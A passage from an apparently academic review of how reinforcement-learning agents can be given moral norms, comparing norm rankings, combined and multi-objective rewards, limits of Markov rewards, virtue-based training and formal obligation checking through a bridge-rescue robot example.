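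|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the norm against personal harm ranks first, saving two lives with the lever improves the score by only 0.002. An agent can therefore score high overall despite a poor record on lower-ranked norms, so the scores on individual norms are more informative.

The ranking is not perfectly strict either. With weights of 200 and 1, a full improvement on the lower norm outweighs any loss of less than 0.005 on the higher one. An agent that pushed someone in 0.4 per cent of episodes could still score higher than one that never pushed anyone, if it did enough better on deaths. β therefore acts as another moral threshold, because it sets how small the risk of pushing must be before better results on deaths can outweigh it.

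Rosen and colleagues tested five policies. One acted at random, one was trained only on the task reward, one was trained on that reward minus a cost for violating norms, and two used standard methods for keeping the cost below a limit. The policy trained with the cost subtracted scored highest in all 14 combinations of chain and scenario for which they report averages. In the world with the lever and the bystander, with personal harm to humans ranked worst, it scored 0.931, compared with 0.704 for the better cost-limiting method and 0.467 for the random policy. The other cost-limiting method and the policy trained only on the task reward scored lower than the random policy.

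An agent can thus learn to follow a ranking from a reward, without rules to reason with. Rosen and colleagues did not test an agent with explicit rules, so their results cannot show whether rules would do better. A randomly acting agent also scored 0.955 in a scenario where it could sacrifice itself, higher than both cost-limiting methods, probably because random moves seldom push anyone into a trolley's path.

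The benchmark penalizes an agent for breaking a norm such as "do not push" only the first time in each episode, which would be risky on the bridge. A robot that had already pushed one person could push others without further penalty under that norm, although any harm to them might still count as a violation of a different norm. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent dilemmas between norms of equal force. Horty's theory can represent them by leaving the two rules unranked.

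### Rescuers that may leave their assigned task

A rescuer can also face a conflict between the person it has promised to save and others it meets on the way. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies this conflict with agents that follow a plan and revise it as they go, instead of learning from rewards. Each agent moves on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, and a user has told it to rescue one of them. Anyone it doesn't reach within 45 time units is lost. It can carry two people at once, and it can enter hazardous areas, though doing so violates a norm.

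Five agents went through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice, once with a time penalty of five units for each step into a hazard and once without. The table gives the results without the penalty.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards as a norm | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | If this raises its utility score | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
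| Utilitarian-deontic | If this raises its utility score | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | If this raises its utility score and the assigned rescue is still possible | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoided hazards as a norm never entered one. Without the time penalty, this strict priority led the deontic agent to lose almost a fifth of the assigned victims, while the amoral agent lost none. With the penalty, the deontic agent rescued 81.3 per cent of assigned victims and the amoral agent only 72.6 per cent, because driving through hazards used up the time that victims had left. Whether the ranking leads to more or fewer rescues therefore depends on how dangerous the forbidden route is, and the ranking contains no information about that danger.

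The dutiful agent ranks avoiding hazards first, then the assigned rescue, then helping everyone else. It treats the assigned rescue as a threshold: the rescue has to happen in time, but not as fast as possible, so the agent can also help others. Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 people per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which was allowed to abandon its assigned victim. The dutiful agent could do this because, unlike the bridge robot, it had access to every deadline.

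These results are only weak evidence against weighing consequences, because the utilitarian agents weighed them very narrowly. Their utility score adds 50 points for each person on board and subtracts 100 for each death and 1 for each unit of time. When an agent considers a detour, it calculates the score only up to the moment it picks up the new victim. Picking up someone five moves away therefore adds 45 points, even if the detour means that the assigned victim dies soon afterwards. An agent that looked further ahead would have counted that death and turned down many of the same detours as the dutiful agent, without a separate rule about keeping its commitments.

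## Combining duties in one reward

A designer could give the robot a single norm, to maximise a reward, instead of rules and a ranking. The reward would have to reflect every duty, so that the policy with the highest return also best fulfils them. Dargasz's combined-reward agent worked this way, and it pushed nobody in 1,000 episodes on the map it had trained on. How well a reward represents several duties depends on the numbers the designer assigns to them, and for some duties no suitable numbers exist.

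### Putting moral conduct before the task

Dargasz took the method for building this reward from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. It starts with three separate rewards:

- *R*₀ is for the task. On the bridge, it is 1 for a delivery.
- *R*ₙ is for violations and is never positive. It is −1 for pushing someone into the water.
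- *R*ₑ is for praiseworthy actions and is never negative. It is 1 for getting the last person out of the water.

A policy is ethically optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from the two moral rewards, *R*ₙ + *R*ₑ. The designer then combines all three:

*R* = *R*₀ + *w*(*R*ₙ + *R*ₑ)

The weight *w* is large enough if every policy optimal for the combined reward is also ethically optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this an ethical embedding. Their algorithm looks for the smallest such weight, so that the moral rewards interfere as little as possible with learning the task.

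Suppose the robot is one move from its delivery address in the bottom left corner of the small map when a person falls in at the dangerous square. A delivery ends the episode, as in Dargasz's training, so the robot must either deliver the package at once or walk four squares to the person, pull them out with its fifth action and deliver the package with its tenth. With γ at 0.9, the returns are as follows.

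| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Total with *w* = 0.5 | Total with *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescue, then deliver | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.04 |

Rescuing first lowers the robot's task return by 0.61 and raises its moral return by 0.66, so the totals are equal when the weight *w* is about 0.93. At any higher weight, rescuing first is the better choice.

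For a given loss on the task, the required weight increases as the moral difference between two policies shrinks. If the episode continued after the delivery, the robot could deliver first and still rescue the person with its seventh action, for a moral return of 0.53. Rescuing first would then gain only 0.12 of moral return for the same loss on the task, and *w* would have to exceed 4.91.

When there are many policies, the algorithm treats each one as a point whose coordinates are its task return and its moral return. For any weight *w*, the best policy lies on the convex hull of these points, which is their outer edge. The algorithm finds the corner with the highest moral return and calculates how large *w* must be for that corner to score higher than the next one along the edge. Dargasz notes that extending the algorithm to actions with uncertain results would take even more computing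 and lose the guarantee.

For the basic bridge map, the algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every episode began in the usual starting state, and 3.56 when it covered all states. The higher number comes from a state in which the robot is about to deliver its package but has to turn back for drowning people, much as in the example. A robot that acts well from the start may never reach that state, but Dargasz trained the agent from random positions, so the agent needed the higher weight.

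Dargasz then trained the agent with a weight of 3.45, which is below this minimum, and does not explain the difference. It may arise because Dargasz estimated the set of states by sampling, so two runs of the algorithm could give different results. At 3.45, the guarantee fails in at least the state that requires 3.56. Even a sufficient weight guarantees only that the optimal policy is ethically optimal, and a trained network may not learn that policy.

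The rule that a delivery ends the episode also affected what agents learned. On another map, where the weight was 2.39, an agent next to its delivery address walked around it while a person was in the water. Dargasz thinks it did so because delivering would have ended the episode before the rescue. A real robot could have dropped off the package on its way.

### Balancing one duty against another

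The weight *w* determines only how much moral conduct counts relative to the delivery. It multiplies both the penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing, so the balance between those two depends on the values Dargasz chose for them beforehand, −1 and 1.

Those numbers implicitly rank the robot's duties. Suppose the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone off the bridge. The push gives an immediate reward of −1, and a rescue with the eighth action is worth 0.48. The total of −0.52 is worse than the 0 for letting the person drown, so the ethically optimal policy is to leave them in the water. This ranking is the reverse of the one the judge taught the reason-based robot.

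Raising the reward for a rescue to 3 would reverse the ranking, since 3 × 0.48 is more than 1. But it would also bring back the incentive to push people in and then rescue them. Pushing a bystander in carries a penalty of 1, and pulling them out with the next action earns 2.7. Any rescue reward large enough to justify a push to save someone farther away also creates this incentive, because rescuing the person the robot pushed takes less time.

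A designer can avoid this by penalising harm instead of rewarding rescues. Suppose the moral reward consists of three penalties:

- 10 for each drowning
- 1 for each push
- 0.01 for each person in the water at each step

The combined reward reproduces the ranking that puts timely rescue first, no pushing second and prompt rescue third. While there is time for the bridge to clear, the robot waits, because the penalty for leaving one person in the water is only 0.1, even if the wait is endless. If someone will drown eight steps later unless the robot goes now, it pushes, because the penalty for the drowning would be 10 × 0.48, or 4.8. When a single person is stuck but not drowning, the penalty is enough to make the robot hurry but never enough to make it push.

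The numbers work only within limits, though. If the fastest rescue takes 23 actions or more, discounting reduces the penalty for a drowning to less than 1, and the robot will not push. Penalties for pushes also add up, so the robot would not push if the bridge were crowded enough, a result some people would approve of. *w* would also have to be much larger than before, so that a few hundredths of a point for a stuck person could outweigh a delivery.

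Choosing numbers is harder still when the duties come from different moral theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent whose designer is unsure which theory is right. The designer could weight each theory's rewards by how likely the theory is to be right and add them up, but the sum would depend on the units. Multiplying one theory's rewards by a million would make that theory dominate the sum without changing the preferences it implies. Utilitarianism and deontology may have no common unit.

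Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose voting. In one version, the program trains a separate voter for each theory and gives it a fixed budget of votes for the episode. In another, it divides each theory's expected returns by how much they typically vary between actions, which removes the units. On the bridge, this division would magnify the duty not to push, because that duty makes no difference in most states and so its returns vary little on average. With fixed budgets, a voter has no incentive to cast fewer votes when little is at stake, and a good compromise cannot win unless it is some voter's first choice.

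### Duties that no reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One kind of task in the paper is a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same return, higher than that of any other policy. Duties often take this form. For example, a duty of timely rescue can be met by any route that gets the person out in time.

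A case with the same structure as one of their examples shows what can go wrong. Suppose a robot goes back and forth across a river with two bridges. To spread the wear, it must always return by the other bridge. Its state includes only which shore it is on.

1. Going out by the left bridge and back by the right must beat using the left both ways. On the way back, the right bridge must therefore earn more than the left.
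2. Going out by the right bridge and back by the left must beat using the right both ways. On the way back, the left bridge must therefore earn more than the right.

No reward can satisfy both conditions. The problem disappears if the state also records which bridge the robot used last.

Eventual rescue has a similar problem. It accepts any delay as long as the rescue comes, so a late rescue should have the same return as an early one. Suppose the robot stands beside a person who is stuck but cannot drown, pulling them out earns 1, and γ is 0.9. After one step of waiting, the rescue is worth only 0.9, so the wait must earn 0.1 to keep the returns equal. But a robot that waits forever then earns 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on, which also adds up to 1, so never rescuing has the same return as a late rescue. If waiting earns less than 0.1, never rescuing becomes the worst option, but every delay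 also lowers the return. Timely rescue does not have this problem, because a penalty for drowning gives every timely rescue the same return of 0.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists. It compares the acceptable policies with policies that differ from them in a single state, and solves the resulting inequalities. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, and under almost all conditions some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who moves a robot to another map may therefore need a new reward for the same duty.

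Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard that requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right ones optimal. They proved that one reward can replace several by this standard only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, such as when the rewards always agree, a strict ranking of the rewards is not equivalent to any weighted sum.

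This does not contradict the ethical embedding, which only has to get the optimal policies right, but it does affect policies that fall short of the optimum. With *w* at 3.56 and no discounting, a robot that delivers every package but pushes someone in one episode out of ten scores 1 − 0.356, or about 0.64. A robot that never pushes anyone and never delivers anything scores 0, although a strict ranking would put it first. Raising *w* only lowers the rate of pushes that a good delivery record can outweigh, as with the weights in MoralityGym. Training seldom reaches the optimum in complex environments, so the ranking of imperfect policies can determine which one a designer ends up with.

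Skalse and Abate also prove that, outside trivial cases, no single reward is equivalent to a norm such as "make as many deliveries as possible, provided the rescue record is good enough". They prove the same of many norms about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to reach the person in time". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which a timely rescue is still possible and penalise the others, but no single reward does this in every environment. These limits apply to single rewards, not to reinforcement learning as a whole, since other algorithms can learn to follow a strict ranking from several rewards.

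### Whether a reward can be a reason

Even a reward that produces the right behaviour may not represent the duties behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik consider whether rewards could count as reasons, so that a negative reward for an action would be a reason against it. They object that an action usually has several reasons for and against it, whereas the agent receives only one number. They also object that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and that one cannot always add them up like numbers.

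Suppose the agent's reward falls by 1 for missing the promised dinner and rises by 5 for saving the drowning child. The total is 4, the same as for a rescue worth 4 that broke no promise, even though the agent owes an apology only in the first case.

Knoks and Slavkovik accept that the objection about only one number does not apply to whole policies. A policy collects many rewards over time, and each could be a separate reason for or against it. On the bridge, the penalty for a push and the reward for a later rescue arrive at different steps. But prompt, timely and eventual rescue can all depend on the same event, and a single reward for pulling someone out cannot show which of them applied.

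A defender of rewards can reply that the agent should keep them in a vector, with one entry for each duty, and combine the entries only when it chooses an action. The robot could then estimate separate returns for deliveries, pushes, drownings and time spent in the water. It could report that it stood still because this avoided a push and delayed the rescue by only one step. Knoks and Slavkovik agree that a vector partly solves the problem. The ethical embedding loses this advantage because it adds the entries together before training, so the trained network estimates only the total.

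A vector still leaves open what to do when its entries favour different actions. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) rank the entries by importance. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, achievement (success at its own task) and comfort, whose behaviour changes with the ranking. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that achievement is a moral value. If it ranks above a moral value, the vehicle will sometimes pursue its task at the expense of that value.

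### Stable dispositions instead of rules and rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and can lead agents to exploit it. They turn instead to virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than on single acts. In their view, an agent should have stable dispositions, such as honesty, that last when its rewards, partners or surroundings change. Designers would test for a disposition by making such changes and observing whether the behaviour persists.

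One method they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, uses a model policy, π₀, that represents virtuous behaviour. Training maximises

*J* = expected return − λ*L*

where *L* is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the model's, and λ sets how much this difference counts. In an experiment inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, a higher λ brought the frequency of the virtuous action closer to the model's.

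On the bridge, π₀ could make the robot likely to head towards anyone in the water. This tendency would serve all three rescue duties without stating any of them, and it would cover people who are stuck even if a designer forgot to reward their rescue. But whoever writes π₀ must still settle the hard cases in advance, such as what the robot should do when a person is blocking the bridge. The parameter λ is another weight, and if it is low, a large enough reward for deliveries will override the tendency.

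Ghasemi and Crowley raise a version of this worry themselves, asking whether all such methods end up reducing ethics to a single number. Their paper is a research plan without experiments. The design they sketch keeps some rules. A filter first enforces constraints that allow no exceptions, and the agent then chooses between a virtuous policy and one that aims at the best outcomes.

### Working backwards from a reward to obligations

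A designer who already has a reward may want to know which duties it covers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a logic called expected act utilitarianism to find out. In their version for policies, an agent ought to bring about *A* if every optimal policy guarantees *A*. The statement *A* can include a probability, as in "the person gets out before drowning, with probability at least 0.9".

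To check an obligation, their program calculates an optimal policy from a model of the environment, removes every action that the policy does not use, and tests whether *A* is true of the remaining behaviour. If several policies are optimal, the program checks only one, although the definition covers them all. In a test with 50,000 states, the checks with reported times took 20 to 25 seconds each.

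On this definition, one reward can create several obligations. In the simple case of one person and a predictable world, a prompt rescue is also timely and eventual. A reward that puts the rescue before the delivery therefore gives the robot all three rescue duties.

In the earlier choice between two routes, however, the optimal policy with γ at 0.9 takes the route that fails one time in five. The robot then ought to rescue the person in time with probability at least 0.8, but has no obligation to reach 0.9. A designer who wanted 0.9 could discover this before deploying the robot.

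"Ought" here refers only to what optimal behavior under the reward guarantees, so a poorly chosen reward can produce bad obligations. In the example of the robot one move from its delivery address, a weight of 0.5 makes it optimal to deliver the package and abandon the person, so according to the logic, the robot ought to abandon them. Incidental details can also become duties. If the only optimal route happens to use the left bridge, the robot ought to use it. And since anything that follows from a guaranteed result is also guaranteed, a duty to rescue someone implies a duty to rescue them or burn the package, as in Ross's paradox. A designer should therefore treat the results as a description of what the reward leads to, and compare them with the duties the robot is supposed to have.

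If an obligation is missing, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy and leave the reward alone. In their example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, but it should avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. The program adjusts the policy to raise this probability whenever it is too low, and to raise the expected return otherwise. This brought the return to almost 120, compared with 142 for the best policy without the obligation. A method that always averaged the two adjustments avoided the playground almost every time, but its return fell below 110. Because the obligation is separate from the reward, designers can see how much it lowers the return.

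The program can also check obligations that follow a violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the drone a duty to go to a checkpoint, forced it north towards the playground instead, and tested whether it then had an obligation to return to its starting point.

In another experiment, agents explored random grid worlds where coins earned them rewards, but they were obliged to avoid the coins with probability above 0.75. A shield blocked forbidden actions during training, so the agents complied. For those that adjusted their policies only to increase the reward, the average probability of meeting the obligation without the shield was below 0.2.
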